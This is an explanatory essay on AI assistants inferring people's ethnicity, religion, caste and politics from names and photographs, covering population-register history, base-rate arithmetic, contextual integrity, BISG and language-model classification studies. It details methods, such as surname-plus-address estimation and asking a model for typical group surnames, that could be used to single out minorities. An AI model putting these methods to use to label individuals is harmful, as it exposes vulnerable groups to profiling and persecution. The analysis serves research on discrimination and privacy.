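# How AI assistants should handle requests to infer people's ethnicity, religion or politics

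## What it means to infer someone's ethnicity, religion or politics

Trait inference means concluding that a person has a certain ethnicity, religion or political view from evidence that does not state it. People have long done this from surnames, accents and clothes. They now also ask AI assistants to do it from text and images, so the companies that build those assistants must decide how the assistants should respond.

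Four people might ask an AI assistant the same question, "What religion is this person?" A police officer asks it about each name on a list. A researcher asks it about every row of a voter file, the list of registered voters that US states compile, to check whether one faith's neighbourhoods get fewer polling stations. A blind user asks it about a family photo from a cousin's wedding. A curious person asks it about a stranger on a train. The evidence may be much the same in each case, but who gets the answer and what they can do with it differ. The assistant can see little of this, because users need not say who they are or, in the officer's case, that they work for the police.

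### Inference and its neighbours

An assistant infers someone's religion when it draws a conclusion about it that goes beyond what is stated or visible. "A man in a dark suit and a turban, in front of a white building with a gold dome" describes what is visible. Adding "he is a Sikh" is an inference, which may well be true, though men of other faiths wear turbans too. If a senator has told interviewers that she is a Methodist, an assistant that repeats this is looking up a public statement. Putting a name to an unknown face is identification, which need not involve religion.

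People can combine these activities, which makes the boundaries between them hard to enforce. Someone who identifies a face can look up the person's name and learn their religion without inferring it, so a rule against inference alone would not prevent this. A rule that treated any mention of a turban as a guess about faith would be too strict, because it would deny the blind user details of the wedding photo that sighted people can see.

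The evidence comes from names, photographs, text and behaviour. Names pass down through families, so a name is evidence of ancestry and only indirectly of belief. How good that evidence is depends heavily on the country. Photographs show faces, clothing and surroundings. Text shows the writer's dialect, choice of subject and opinions on related questions. Behaviour is recorded when people travel, buy things, and like or befriend others online.

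Inference from behaviour shows most clearly how a machine can arrive at a trait that nobody disclosed. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, the privacy scholars Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) describe how developers usually infer political orientation. Developers collect whatever data they can from the profiles of social media users who state their party, including their number of friends. They train a model to learn which patterns go with "Democrat" and which with "Republican", then run it on users who stated no party. They can do all this without defining political orientation or explaining why a friend count should bear on it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complex and shifting concept onto whatever data happen to be available. They use the idea to argue against the belief that AI can infer everything from everything.

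People who announce their party may also differ from people who keep quiet. A model trained on the first group may therefore be unreliable for the second, whose politics it is used to infer. Still, a crude correlation can be good enough for an advertiser or a secret police force, even if it captures nothing that a political scientist would recognise as a political view.

An assistant can respond to such a request in several ways. It can refuse, or explain that the evidence is too weak to support a conclusion, as is often true of a photo of a stranger. It can give a hedged answer that states an estimate, its basis and its uncertainty, for example that Singh is a common surname among Sikhs but many Hindus have it too. It can answer only for a group, telling a researcher roughly what share of a voter file belongs to a faith without labeling any individual voter. Or it can answer fully. The choice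 between the last two depends on the difference between aggregate inference, which estimates the make-up of a group, and individual inference, which labels one identifiable person.

An assistant can make mistakes at both ends of that range. If it names someone's religion because they have a beard, it has made an ungrounded inference, a conclusion about a person that the material does not support. Refusing to help the researcher count polling stations would be over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request that would have done no harm.

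### Why these three traits

A wrong guess about someone's ethnicity, religion or politics can do more harm than a wrong guess about their favourite football team. Ethnicity and religion are protected traits, meaning that law or policy protects people from discrimination based on them. Political views belong in the same group, even though fewer laws cover them. Much of the reason for protecting these traits is historical. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) reviews ten cases in which population records were used in major human rights abuses, or in which officials tried to build record systems that invited such use.

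The Netherlands is the best-known example. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics bureau, praised a new population register that would follow every resident "from cradle to grave" and help town halls and social research. Germany invaded two years later. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, then head of the registration office, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies. The German history-teaching site Lernen aus der Geschichte reproduces a report from the occupation that lists 139,787 people registered as Jews, out of about 9 million people, and another 19,828 whom the occupiers classed as part-Jewish. Lentz also developed the identity card. According to Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*, officials stamped a large "J" on the cards of Jews, and each card had a unique number that an ordinary policeman could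 check against the registers, so even a nearly perfect forgery could fail.

Seltzer and Anderson put the death rate of Dutch Jews at 73%, against 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. That comparison is weak evidence about registers on its own, since the three occupations differed in many ways, and EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text from a European network of Holocaust archives, treats the gap as something historians still have to explain. A comparison within the Netherlands is more telling. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews did, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registering. (People who had already fled once may also have been quicker to hide.)

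Rwandan identity cards recorded whether the holder was Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. Piton (2019), in *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace ?*, a history of the cards, traces this entry to booklets that the Belgian colonial administration issued from 1930. Governments after independence kept it. In 1994 extremists in power organised the mass killing of Tutsi. Human Rights Watch's *Leave None to Tell the Story* counts more than half a million people killed within a hundred days, three quarters of the country's Tutsi; Piton gives a range of 800,000 to a million. Seltzer and Anderson report that the killers used the registration system behind the cards, although its exact role was still unclear in 2001.

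The cards were less decisive than the usual account suggests. Piton recounts the testimony of Jovithe Ryaka, a Tutsi who lost his papers some time after war broke out in 1990. A clerk who played football with him wrote "Hutu" on the replacement and said it would be useful one day. The mayor noticed, fined the clerk 500 francs and issued a new card that read "Tutsi". Another survivor, Claudette, had a Hutu card and had lived as a Hutu. When the genocide began, rumours spread about her family, and a delegation went to her father's home region to ask around. They were told that her grandfather had once been known as a Tutsi, and killers murdered her father and grandfather. Extremist newspapers had warned for years that Tutsi forged their papers, so when killers distrusted a card, they inferred ethnicity from people's bodies and from what neighbours knew.

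Both correct and incorrect labels can lead to harm. Police used the registers to find Dutch Jews, and a militiaman who goes by height will pick out tall Hutu as well as Tutsi. Even a "correct" label is correct only by the persecutor's own rules. Claudette's family had been Hutu for all practical purposes until somebody decided that a grandfather's reputation mattered more.

Describing only groups does not fully protect people either. *Netherlands during Holocaust*, a teaching resource from Consider the Source New York, describes "dot maps" that showed where Jews lived in each district and helped the Nazis organise deportations. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and the army used them in the internment. Seltzer and Anderson use the term mesodata for such figures, which name nobody but are detailed enough for a squad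 to work out which streets to visit.

One remedy is to hold no such data, and the Dutch authorities dropped religion from both the census and the population register soon after the war. But Seltzer and Anderson note that in the United States and Britain, advocates for some vulnerable minorities have been among the strongest supporters of detailed ethnic statistics, because programmes to redress discrimination depend on them.

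### The base-rate problem

The law forced Jews to declare themselves, so the Dutch officials did not have to infer who was Jewish. Inference matters where no such register exists, and its errors accumulate there in a way that is not visible in a single accuracy figure. This happens because of the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait.

Suppose that 1% of a city of one million people, or 10,000 residents, belong to a religious minority. A classifier, meaning a program that sorts people into categories, is right 95% of the time for members and 95% of the time for everyone else. Run on the whole city, it flags 9,500 members and misses 500. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 non-members, which comes to 49,500 people. The share of flagged people who really are members is therefore

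9,500 / (9,500 + 49,500) ≈ 16%.

Roughly five out of six people the classifier flags do not belong to the minority. A program that never flagged anybody would be useless, yet it would classify 99% of the city's residents correctly, which is a higher overall accuracy than this classifier's. For even half the flags to be correct, the error rate among non-members would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%. If the minority made up 30% of the city, 89% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

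On the Dutch figures, this classifier would have flagged about 133,000 of the registered Jews and some 443,000 other people. A police force willing to question everyone flagged would have had 95% of its intended victims on the list. It would be a mistake to take comfort from the 16%, because false alarms protect people only if the user of the list cares about avoiding them.

A researcher who only needs to know the minority's share of the city can correct for the classifier's errors if the error rates are known. The classifier flags 5.9% of the city, although the minority makes up only 1%. If the true share is p, the flagged share should be 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p), and setting that equal to 0.059 gives the correct answer, p = 0.01. The estimate for the group can therefore be accurate even when most of the people flagged don't belong to it. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same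 in this city as where they were measured, which is often doubtful.

### Contextual integrity

The most influential account of when a correct answer is acceptable is Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of the setting it came from. Patients can therefore tell doctors things they would keep from an employer without any loss of privacy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five facts needed to judge a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes (with consent, in confidence, under a warrant and so on). A change in any one of them may change the judgment. If a fellow protester notices you at a rally and a police camera records you there, the information is the same, but the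 recipient and the terms are different.

This explains why the four askers seem so different. The relatives in the wedding photo probably expect a cousin to know their religion. People who let fellow worshippers see them pray have not agreed to be put on a police list.

Nissenbaum also argues that the norms governing a fact still apply when someone infers it instead of being told it. This is her answer to the common defence that a conclusion drawn from public information can't invade anyone's privacy. If the norm is that Facebook learns a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, inferring it from a list of friends breaches the norm on its face. The same reasoning applies to religion and politics.

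Under Nissenbaum's theory, a flow of information that breaches an existing norm may still be acceptable. She presumes that existing norms are right, but a new flow can be justified if it better serves the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. An audit that uncovers discrimination might pass that test. The theory's weak point is its presumption in favor of existing norms, which Nissenbaum concedes critics may call naive, since some practices are entrenched only because they suit the powerful. The theory is also less useful where people disagree about what the norm is.

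Building the idea into an assistant is harder still. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) criticises researchers' tendency to borrow its vocabulary and then encode a fixed list of norms, taken from legal codes, surveys or their own judgement. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) reports that language models represent contextual privacy norms internally with near-perfect accuracy, yet violate them in up to 42% of test scenarios, so knowledge of the norms may not be the main obstacle. Even a model that always followed the norms would have to take the recipient on trust, because its only information about the person asking is usually what that person chose to type.

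## Guessing ethnicity, sect and caste from names

Almost every list of people includes their names, so names are the evidence someone with a list is most likely to have. Researchers can check how well names predict race because a few southern US states ask voters to state their race when they register. The imaginary classifier in the base-rate example was right 95% of the time for everybody. Real methods are less accurate overall, and much less accurate for some groups than for others.

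### Combining a surname with an address

The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Elliott, Morrison and colleagues developed it at RAND, a US research institute, and described it in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (2009). They designed it for health insurers that wanted to find racial disparities among their members but often didn't know their members' race. Researchers and regulators have since used it to look for discrimination in many other fields.

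BISG starts from a table in which the Census Bureau gives the racial make-up of everyone with a particular surname. It then adjusts those shares for the neighbourhood:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to the race. The second is the share of that race's members who live in that place. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results for all the races must be rescaled to add up to 100%.

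Suppose 53% of people with a certain surname are Black, 42% are White and 5% are other. One of them lives in a neighbourhood where a Black person is 8 times as likely to live as a White person, and someone in the "other" group is twice as likely as a White person. Multiplying gives 0.53 × 8 = 4.24 for Black, 0.42 × 1 = 0.42 for White and 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 for other. Dividing each by their total, 4.76, gives about 89%, 9% and 2%. The address raises the estimate that the person is Black from 53% to 89%. If the same person moves to a neighbourhood where the 8 and the 1 are swapped, that estimate falls to 13%.

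The multiplication is valid only if surname and place are independent among people of the same race, which isn't quite true. As Dasanaike and Imai (2026) point out in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans all count as Asian but tend to have different surnames and live in different places. The census table also leaves out surnames with fewer than 100 holders, which excludes about 10% of the population. For these people, BISG's estimate is just the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. In the two states that Dasanaike and Imai checked, this happened to 16–18% of Asian voters, compared with 6–11% of White voters.

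Political scientists adopted the method because most states, including California, do not ask voters for their race. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, uses BISG for this reason. Imai and Khanna (2016), in *Improving Ecological Inference by Predicting Individual Ethnicity from Voter Registration Records*, tested it on 9.2 million voters in Florida, which does ask for race. They gave each voter the most probable label and compared it with the voter's own answer.

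Using surname and census block, BISG misclassified 15% of voters overall, but the error rate was 6% for White voters, 32% for Black voters and 53% for Asian voters. Using surnames alone, it misclassified 84% of Black voters, because Black and White Americans share so many surnames, a legacy of slavery.

The base rate matters here too. BISG wrongly labelled only 0.7% of non-Asian voters as Asian, but Asian voters made up just 2% of the Florida electorate, so roughly four in ten of the "Asian" labels were wrong.

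### Asking a language model instead

BISG needs census tables that few other countries publish. Language models don't need these tables, because their training text mentions the ethnicity or religion of many named people. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) tested in January how well models can infer ethnicity. Each prompt gave a name and a location and asked for one category from a list, with no worked examples and no reason for asking. Dasanaike ran six models on 10,000 voters in Florida and 10,000 in North Carolina, with each state's sample split equally among four races.

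Google's Gemini 3 Flash was right for 83.8% of the Florida voters and 83.5% of those in North Carolina, compared with 68.2% and 68.9% for BISG. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.5% and 80.5%, and two large open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-4.7, scored between 74% and 79%. OpenAI's smaller GPT-4.1-mini came next. Only the smallest model, GLM-4.7-Flash, did worse than BISG, and only in Florida.

The comparison was a little unfair to BISG, which used only surname and county, while the models also saw first and middle names. When Dasanaike gave Gemini only a surname and county, its Florida score dropped to 76.0%. With the same limited information, GPT-4o beat BISG by less than two points, and the other four models scored below BISG. Much of the models' advantage therefore came from first and middle names. Removing the county but keeping the full name lowered Gemini's score by only one point.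 Using counties also put BISG at a disadvantage, because it depends on location more than the language models do, and a county is much less precise than the census blocks that Imai and Khanna used.

The balanced sample widened the gap further. The table shows each method's recall in Florida (the percentage of a group's members it labelled correctly) beside the group's actual share of the state's voters. The shares come from Argyle and Barber (2024), *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*.

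| Race | Share of Florida voters, 2018 | BISG recall | Gemini 3 Flash recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64.8% | 86.8% | 88.4% |
| Black | 13.8% | 48.8% | 81.7% |
| Hispanic | 16.8% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| Asian | 2.0% | 48.5% | 72.8% |

BISG does badly on Black and Asian voters, who make up half of the balanced sample but less than a sixth of the real electorate. Its formula has the real proportions built in. When one voter in fifty is Asian, a method will be right most often if it rarely uses that label, but this leads to many errors in a sample where one voter in four is Asian. Weighting the four recall figures by the real shares brings BISG up to about 81% and Gemini to about 88%, which cuts Gemini's lead from nearly 16 points to 7.

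In a separate test on 1,000 local elected officials, about 65% of whom were White, Gemini also did better than BISG, scoring 90.4% to BISG's 84.5%. A method that combined names with photographs scored 88.8%, so the photographs helped less than a better reading of the name.

The balanced result is still useful because it measures how well a method does for each group, and for a Black voter in Florida the difference between 49% and 82% is large. The pattern was similar in North Carolina, where Gemini identified 80.0% of Black voters, compared with 53.1% for BISG, and did very slightly worse than BISG on White voters.

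Memorisation of voter files is unlikely to explain most of the result. North Carolina puts its file online, so the models may well have trained on it, but most of them did nearly as well on Florida's file, which the state releases only on request. Skilled prompting was not essential. Across six wordings, accuracy on a small Florida sample ranged from 75.7% to 81.3%. Letting models reason at length before answering helped in some tests and hurt in others.

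### Sect in Lebanon, caste in India

Lebanon's voter register records each person's religious sect, so Dasanaike could repeat the test on religion, using 500 people from each of seven sects. Gemini was right 64.3% of the time overall, compared with 14% for random guessing. Accuracy varied so much between sects that the overall figure is a poor guide to any one of them. Gemini correctly labelled 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters, 86.4% of Shia, 77.0% of Maronites (Lebanon's largest Christian community) and 76.8% of Sunnis, but only 55.2% of Druze and 45.2% of Roman Orthodox. For Roman Catholics it was right 12.2% of the time, below the 14% expected by chance.

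Armenian names stand out in Lebanon, and Shia families often use names such as Hussein and Ali. The other Christian sects overlap in the names they choose, so any method may struggle to tell them apart by name. The labels may also have made the task harder. "Roman Orthodox" is a literal translation of the name of the church English speakers usually call Greek Orthodox, and "Roman Catholic" may likewise mean Greek Catholic. Weaker models did much worse on some sects. DeepSeek v3.2 recognised 5.6% of the Druze and GLM-4.7-Flash almost none, though both did passably on Shia voters.

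For India, Dasanaike used the official categories that govern reserved seats and jobs. Scheduled Castes are the Dalit communities that higher castes historically treated as untouchable, and Scheduled Tribes are indigenous peoples. "Other Backward Classes" covers other disadvantaged castes, and everyone else is "general".

Some parliamentary seats are reserved for members of a Scheduled Caste and others for members of a Scheduled Tribe. Gemini correctly identified which of the two groups an MP belonged to for 129 of the 130 MPs from these seats. This is the paper's most impressive result, but it deserves the least weight. MPs are public figures, and a great deal of text names them along with their constituencies, so Gemini may have recalled published facts about them rather than inferring their group from their names.

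Two sets of less famous people give a better idea of Gemini's accuracy. It sorted landowners in the state of Bihar into the four categories with 74.0% accuracy, and elected village heads in Rajasthan with 57.0%. For Scheduled Castes, accuracy was 97.3% in Bihar and 48.0% in Rajasthan. Surnames such as Paswan and Dusadh indicate a caste in Bihar, while the Rajasthan names lack consistent markers. For Scheduled Tribes, accuracy was higher in Rajasthan, at 72.0% against 58.7% in Bihar. Each of these caste and tribe figures is based on only 75 people, so the difference for Scheduled Tribes amounts to ten people, but the difference for Scheduled Castes is far too large to be due to sampling.

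No single figure can therefore describe how accurately caste can be inferred from names. To hedge honestly, an assistant would need to know how naming works in the relevant state and community, and a model that is reliable on the surname Paswan gives no outward sign that it is unreliable on the name of a village head from Rajasthan. The errors also don't look like errors to the person reading them. In Rajasthan, GLM-4.7 correctly identified 4.0% of Scheduled Caste village heads and 85.3% of those in the general category, which suggests that it often defaulted to "general" when a name gave little indication of caste.

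Dasanaike does not report any refusals. The prompts asked outright for a named person's race, sect or caste. Refusals were probably rare, because frequent ones would have lowered the scores or required Dasanaike to explain how they were counted. But the study did not test refusal, and a model that answers a bare classification prompt might behave differently if the user's purpose were clear.

People also don't need the large model for long. On US voters, small models that Dasanaike adapted to the task, and that run on consumer hardware, came within about four points of Gemini. One of them beat BISG in Florida, scoring 79.7% against 76.2% on the same 300 voters. In Lebanon, the best small model fell more than ten points short of Gemini. A researcher who runs a model locally doesn't have to send voters' names to a company's servers. The company also can't refuse the request, which people on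 both sides cite when they argue about whether refusals are worthwhile.

### Whom the methods get wrong

People can't treat BISG's errors as random noise, because they vary with neighborhood income. Argyle and Barber plotted the errors against the median income of each voter's census tract, an area of a few thousand people. BISG misclassified nearly half of the Black voters in tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of those in the wealthiest tracts.

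As the worked example above shows, a surname like Johnson or Brown is common among both Black and White Americans, so the neighbourhood decides the result, and wealthy neighbourhoods are mostly White. BISG therefore makes errors on "local minorities", people whose race differs from that of most of their neighbours. A study that used BISG to test whether Black professionals get worse mortgage terms would leave many of them out of its Black sample.

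Dasanaike repeated the exercise in North Carolina. BISG's error rate for Black voters rose from about 40% in the poorest areas to over 65% in the richest, or 3.7 percentage points for every additional $10,000 of local income. Gemini's error rate for Black voters had no statistically significant relationship with local income, presumably because Gemini uses location less mechanically. However, the result was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), so a weaker bias may remain. For Hispanic voters, both methods made more mistakes as local incomes rose.

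Marriage causes another systematic error. Most American women who marry take their husband's surname, and if he is of another race, the name is evidence of his ancestry and not hers. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) measured the effect across six states with a version of BISG that also uses first names. The method correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women. About half of that gap disappeared when Dasanaike left out women who shared a surname with a partner of another race. North Carolina's old voter files allowed a more direct test because they show women's surnames before they changed them. Among Hispanic women who shared a surname with a man of another race, the method correctly classified 10.9% using their current surname and 50.6% using their earlier one.

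*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) tested four widely used name-based tools on 19,924 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals and had reported their race and ethnicity in a survey. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 86%, even with partly correct answers counted as correct. The best tool mislabelled fewer than 10% of White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese respondents, but between 55% and 80% of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African respondents.

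Lockhart and colleagues conclude from this that better data and cleverer statistics cannot remove the disparity, because a tool measures only a rough cultural consensus about who tends to have a name and cannot distinguish groups that share names. Dasanaike's results cast some doubt on how close the older tools had come to that limit, at least for Black Americans, since Gemini used full names and recognised many more Black voters than BISG did. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, though, because one covers voters and the other social scientists. The Lebanese results support Lockhart and colleagues better, since even Gemini, the strongest of the six models there, could not pick out Roman Catholics.

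Lockhart and colleagues ask researchers to consider "critical refusal", meaning that sometimes the right decision is not to build or use a tool that infers race from names. They do not conclude that nobody should ever make such inferences. But scholars seldom infer disability or sexuality from names, however useful the information would be, and Lockhart and colleagues see no good reason to be more relaxed about race. The obvious reply is that studies of discrimination often need data on race that the records lack.

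Another of their principles partly answers that reply. Inference from names is well suited to studying how people react to names. For example, a study of whether journal editors treat authors with East Asian names worse depends on what the names suggest to editors, not on the authors' own identities.

### Good totals from poor labels

Imai and Khanna wanted to know what share of each race had voted in 2008, not to label individuals, and their method worked well for this. Averaged over Florida's precincts, their estimate of turnout was off by 0.3 percentage points for White voters, 0.7 for Black voters and 1.1 for Latino voters, though by 4.0 for Asian voters. Two standard techniques that use only precinct totals underestimated Black turnout by 10 and 13 points.

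Even the version that used surnames alone, which missed 84% of Black voters when used to label individual voters, estimated Black turnout to within a percentage point. This was possible because Imai and Khanna used the probabilities themselves instead of rounding them to labels, counting a voter with a 40% chance of being Black as 0.4 of a Black voter. The errors also had little relation to whether people voted, so they largely cancelled out.

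Rounding each person's probabilities to the more likely label removes this advantage. Suppose 100 people each have a 60% chance of being White and a 40% chance of being Black. Adding up the probabilities gives 40 Black people, which is about right, but rounding gives 100 White people and no Black people. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, found this problem in a commercial voter file that campaigns and academics use widely. Its labels put the Black share of North Carolina's voters 28.2% below the share who described themselves as Black. A little over two fifths of that shortfall came from rounding and the rest from faulty probabilities. Compared with the vendor's own probabilities, the labels undercounted voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states.

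Labels also make differences between groups look smaller than they are. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, work this out for two groups in one place, on the assumption that the outcome does not depend on a person's name once race and place are fixed. Let a be the share of people labelled White who are really Black, and b the share of people labelled Black who are really White. Then

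measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b).

If a is 10% and b is 20%, a true gap of ten points will appear as seven, even when the underlying probabilities are perfect.

That is a practical problem for anyone who uses an assistant as Dasanaike did in January, with prompts that ask for one label per person. A researcher who has a model label a voter file and then counts the labels may get less accurate totals than BISG's probabilities would have given, even though the model is more accurate on individuals. Dasanaike compared such counts with census figures in six countries. Gemini labelled 80.2% of a sample of Indian voters as Hindu and 13.9% as Muslim, against 79.8% and 14.2% in the census. With samples of 500 to 1,000 people, chance alone can move such figures by two or three points, so agreement that close is partly luck. The totals were less accurate elsewhere. Gemini labelled 24.7% of Ugandans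 as Baganda, against 16.5% in the census, and 0.2% of Costa Ricans as Indigenous, against 2.4%.

Keeping the probabilities still leaves some bias. Asian women who take the surname of a husband of another race differ politically from other Asian women, so leaving many of them out changes the result. In the study of married names, Dasanaike found that this omission nearly doubled the estimated gap in party registration between Asian men and women, even with a recent technique that corrects other errors in the probabilities.

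Lockhart and colleagues recommend aggregate estimates over individual labels, and the recommendation is statistically sound. But an assistant would find it hard to apply as a rule, because BISG produces group totals by computing a probability for every named person on the list. A researcher needs only the sum of those probabilities, but someone who wants to single out members of a group could sort the same list to find the most likely ones.

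*ℓBISG* makes the line even harder to draw. Chasalow and colleagues ask a language model for lists of names typical of each group, not about any individual, so the request looks like a question about culture. Such lists are unreliable by themselves. The model's list of Asian surnames included Lee, but most Florida voters called Lee are White or Black, and the list doesn't reflect how few Asian voters the state has.

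Chasalow and colleagues correct for this with geography. They group similar names into clusters and compare how common each cluster is in each district with how common each group is there. If a cluster turns up mainly where the Druze live, its names are probably Druze. With enough districts, the comparison yields actual frequencies. In tests on US voters, the 1900 US census and the Lebanese register, the corrected probabilities were about as good as those from methods that need official name tables. The approach extends BISG to countries where nobody could use it before. It needs only a list of typical surnames from an assistant, and few people would think to refuse that request.

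## Guessing politics and other traits from photographs

Few surnames reveal how a person votes, so anyone who wants to know a stranger's politics needs other evidence, and a photograph is often the easiest to get. It may show the person's face, along with clothes, jewellery, a flag on the wall or the street outside. People choose most of their surroundings and can leave them out of a picture. Someone who hangs a campaign poster in the window wants passers-by to see it, and a crucifix over a bed is good evidence of its owner's religion. People don't choose their facial features, so if faces did reveal political views, people could not hide those views from anyone with a camera.

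In practice, the face is hard to separate from its surroundings. People choose their beards, make-up and expressions, as they do their surroundings, and the angle of a selfie changes the apparent shape of the jaw. Much of the dispute about face studies is over which of these the software picks up.

### A million profile pictures

The best-known study, Kosinski's *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), comes from Stanford's business school. It used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain who had stated their political orientation. About nine in ten came from a dating website and the rest from Facebook. Kosinski cropped each picture tightly around the face and ran it through VGGFace2, an existing face-recognition program that turns a face into a list of 2,048 numbers. People normally use these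 numbers to check whether two pictures show the same person. Kosinski instead trained a simple statistical model to predict from them whether someone was liberal or conservative, then tested it on people whose pictures were not in the training data.

The model scored 72% on American dating-site users and between 70% and 73% on the other groups. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, gender and ethnicity, the scores fell by 3.5 points on average, so demographics explained only part of the result. A 100-question personality test scored 66% at predicting the Facebook users' politics, compared with 73% for the model using their pictures. Kosinski also cites a score of 55% for human judges, but that figure comes from a review of earlier studies, so the humans and the model were not tested on the same photographs.

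Apparent ethnicity is easier for software to infer. Kosinski used the commercial program Face++ to sort faces into four ethnic categories, and its labels matched a research assistant's on 88% of 27,023 pictures. This figure measures agreement about how people look, which may differ from how they identify.

The 72% is a pairwise accuracy. When the model scores the faces of one liberal and one conservative, each picked at random, it gives the conservative the more conservative score 72% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%. This does not mean that the model would label 72 out of 100 strangers correctly, because the test guarantees that exactly one of the two people is a conservative, and someone judging a single stranger has no such guarantee.

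Labelling one person at a time is harder. Suppose that the scores of liberals and of conservatives each follow a bell curve of the same width. A pairwise accuracy of 72% then puts the peaks of the two curves about 0.83 standard deviations apart, which is the figure Kosinski gives, and the curves overlap heavily. If half the population is liberal and half conservative, the best cut-off is midway between the peaks, and the share of people the model labels correctly is

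Φ(0.83 / 2) ≈ 66%,

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean.

Kosinski left out dating-site users who called themselves centrists, chose some other label or did not know their politics, and they made up about half of the site's users. Both of the model's labels, liberal and conservative, are wrong for these people. Out of 100 users picked at random, the model would therefore label about 33 correctly, which is two thirds of the 50 or so who had picked a side.

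The rarer a view is, the larger the share of people wrongly flagged as holding it. Suppose 5% of a country supports a banned party, and a program separates supporters from everyone else as well as Kosinski's model separated liberals from conservatives. With the same cut-off, in a crowd of 1,000 it would flag 33 of the 50 supporters and 323 of the other 950 people, so only about 9% of those flagged would be supporters. That is nearly twice the share that random picking would give, which might satisfy an advertiser, but police who questioned everyone flagged would question about ten non-supporters for every supporter.

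### Beards, make-up and camera angles

Kosinski tested a few explanations for the 2021 result. Among Facebook users, head direction predicted politics with 58% pairwise accuracy and facial expression with 57%, while glasses and facial hair barely beat chance. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly. Together, these features reached 59%, well short of the model's 73%. Most of the model's advantage over chance therefore came from something Kosinski had not measured, though Kosinski accepts that better measurements of pose, expression and grooming might account for all of it.

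Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell of Google and the Princeton psychologist Todorov had already argued for that kind of explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, which criticised an earlier study by Wang and Kosinski. In that study, a similar model trained on dating-site photographs could tell a gay man from a straight man in 81% of pairs, and a lesbian from a straight woman in 71%. Wang and Kosinski thought the main differences were in face shape and suggested that hormones before birth caused them. Their critics asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions, many of them about how they looked and dressed. For pairs of women, they tried a simple rule of guessing that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither did. The rule was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about things such as hair length, lipstick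 and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, almost matching the face model's 71%.

They also think straight men take more of their selfies from slightly below, which makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. Software could then mistake a low camera angle for a heavier jaw.

The survey shows that grooming could explain the model's score for women, but not that it did, because the respondents were not the people in the photographs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from an early study, in which human judges picked out gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52% from Facebook pictures that friends had posted. Most of what the judges could see seems to have come from how the men chose to present themselves.

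Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) noted in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* that nobody had yet mapped which parts of a photograph led the software to call a face left-wing or right-wing.

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, set out to remove the cues that people control. They used portraits of 591 people recruited at a private American university, most of them young and liberal. Everyone wore the same black T-shirt, took off their jewellery, wiped away their make-up, shaved off any facial hair and pulled their hair back. They relaxed their faces and looked straight into a camera at eye level. Each person also answered five questions that placed them on a scale from liberal to conservative. The model had to predict that score from the face, after the researchers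 had subtracted whatever age, gender and ethnicity could predict. (They recorded ethnicity only as white or not white.)

The correlation between the predicted and real scores was 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect prediction. The face therefore accounted for about 5% of the variation in political scores (0.22 squared). Kosinski and colleagues convert the 72% from 2021 into a correlation of 0.38, and the same conversion turns 0.22 into a pairwise accuracy of between 62% and 63%. Age, gender and ethnicity alone predicted politics about as well as the face did, with a correlation of 0.23, almost entirely because the women were more liberal than the men. Combining them with the face raised the correlation to 0.31.

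The model also worked on official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians, though less well. The correlation was 0.13 overall and 0.08 for the British politicians. This makes it less likely that the laboratory result was a fluke of one group of students.

The abstract reports a correlation of 0.21 for human judges, nearly the same as the software's, but that figure came from averaging 11 ratings for each of the 145 photographs that had that many. With a single rating per photograph, the correlation was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The 0.21 was also the highest value in the series, and the correlation fell back to 0.02 at 13 ratings, when only 59 photographs were left. Crowds may notice something in faces that individuals miss, but this is weak evidence for it.

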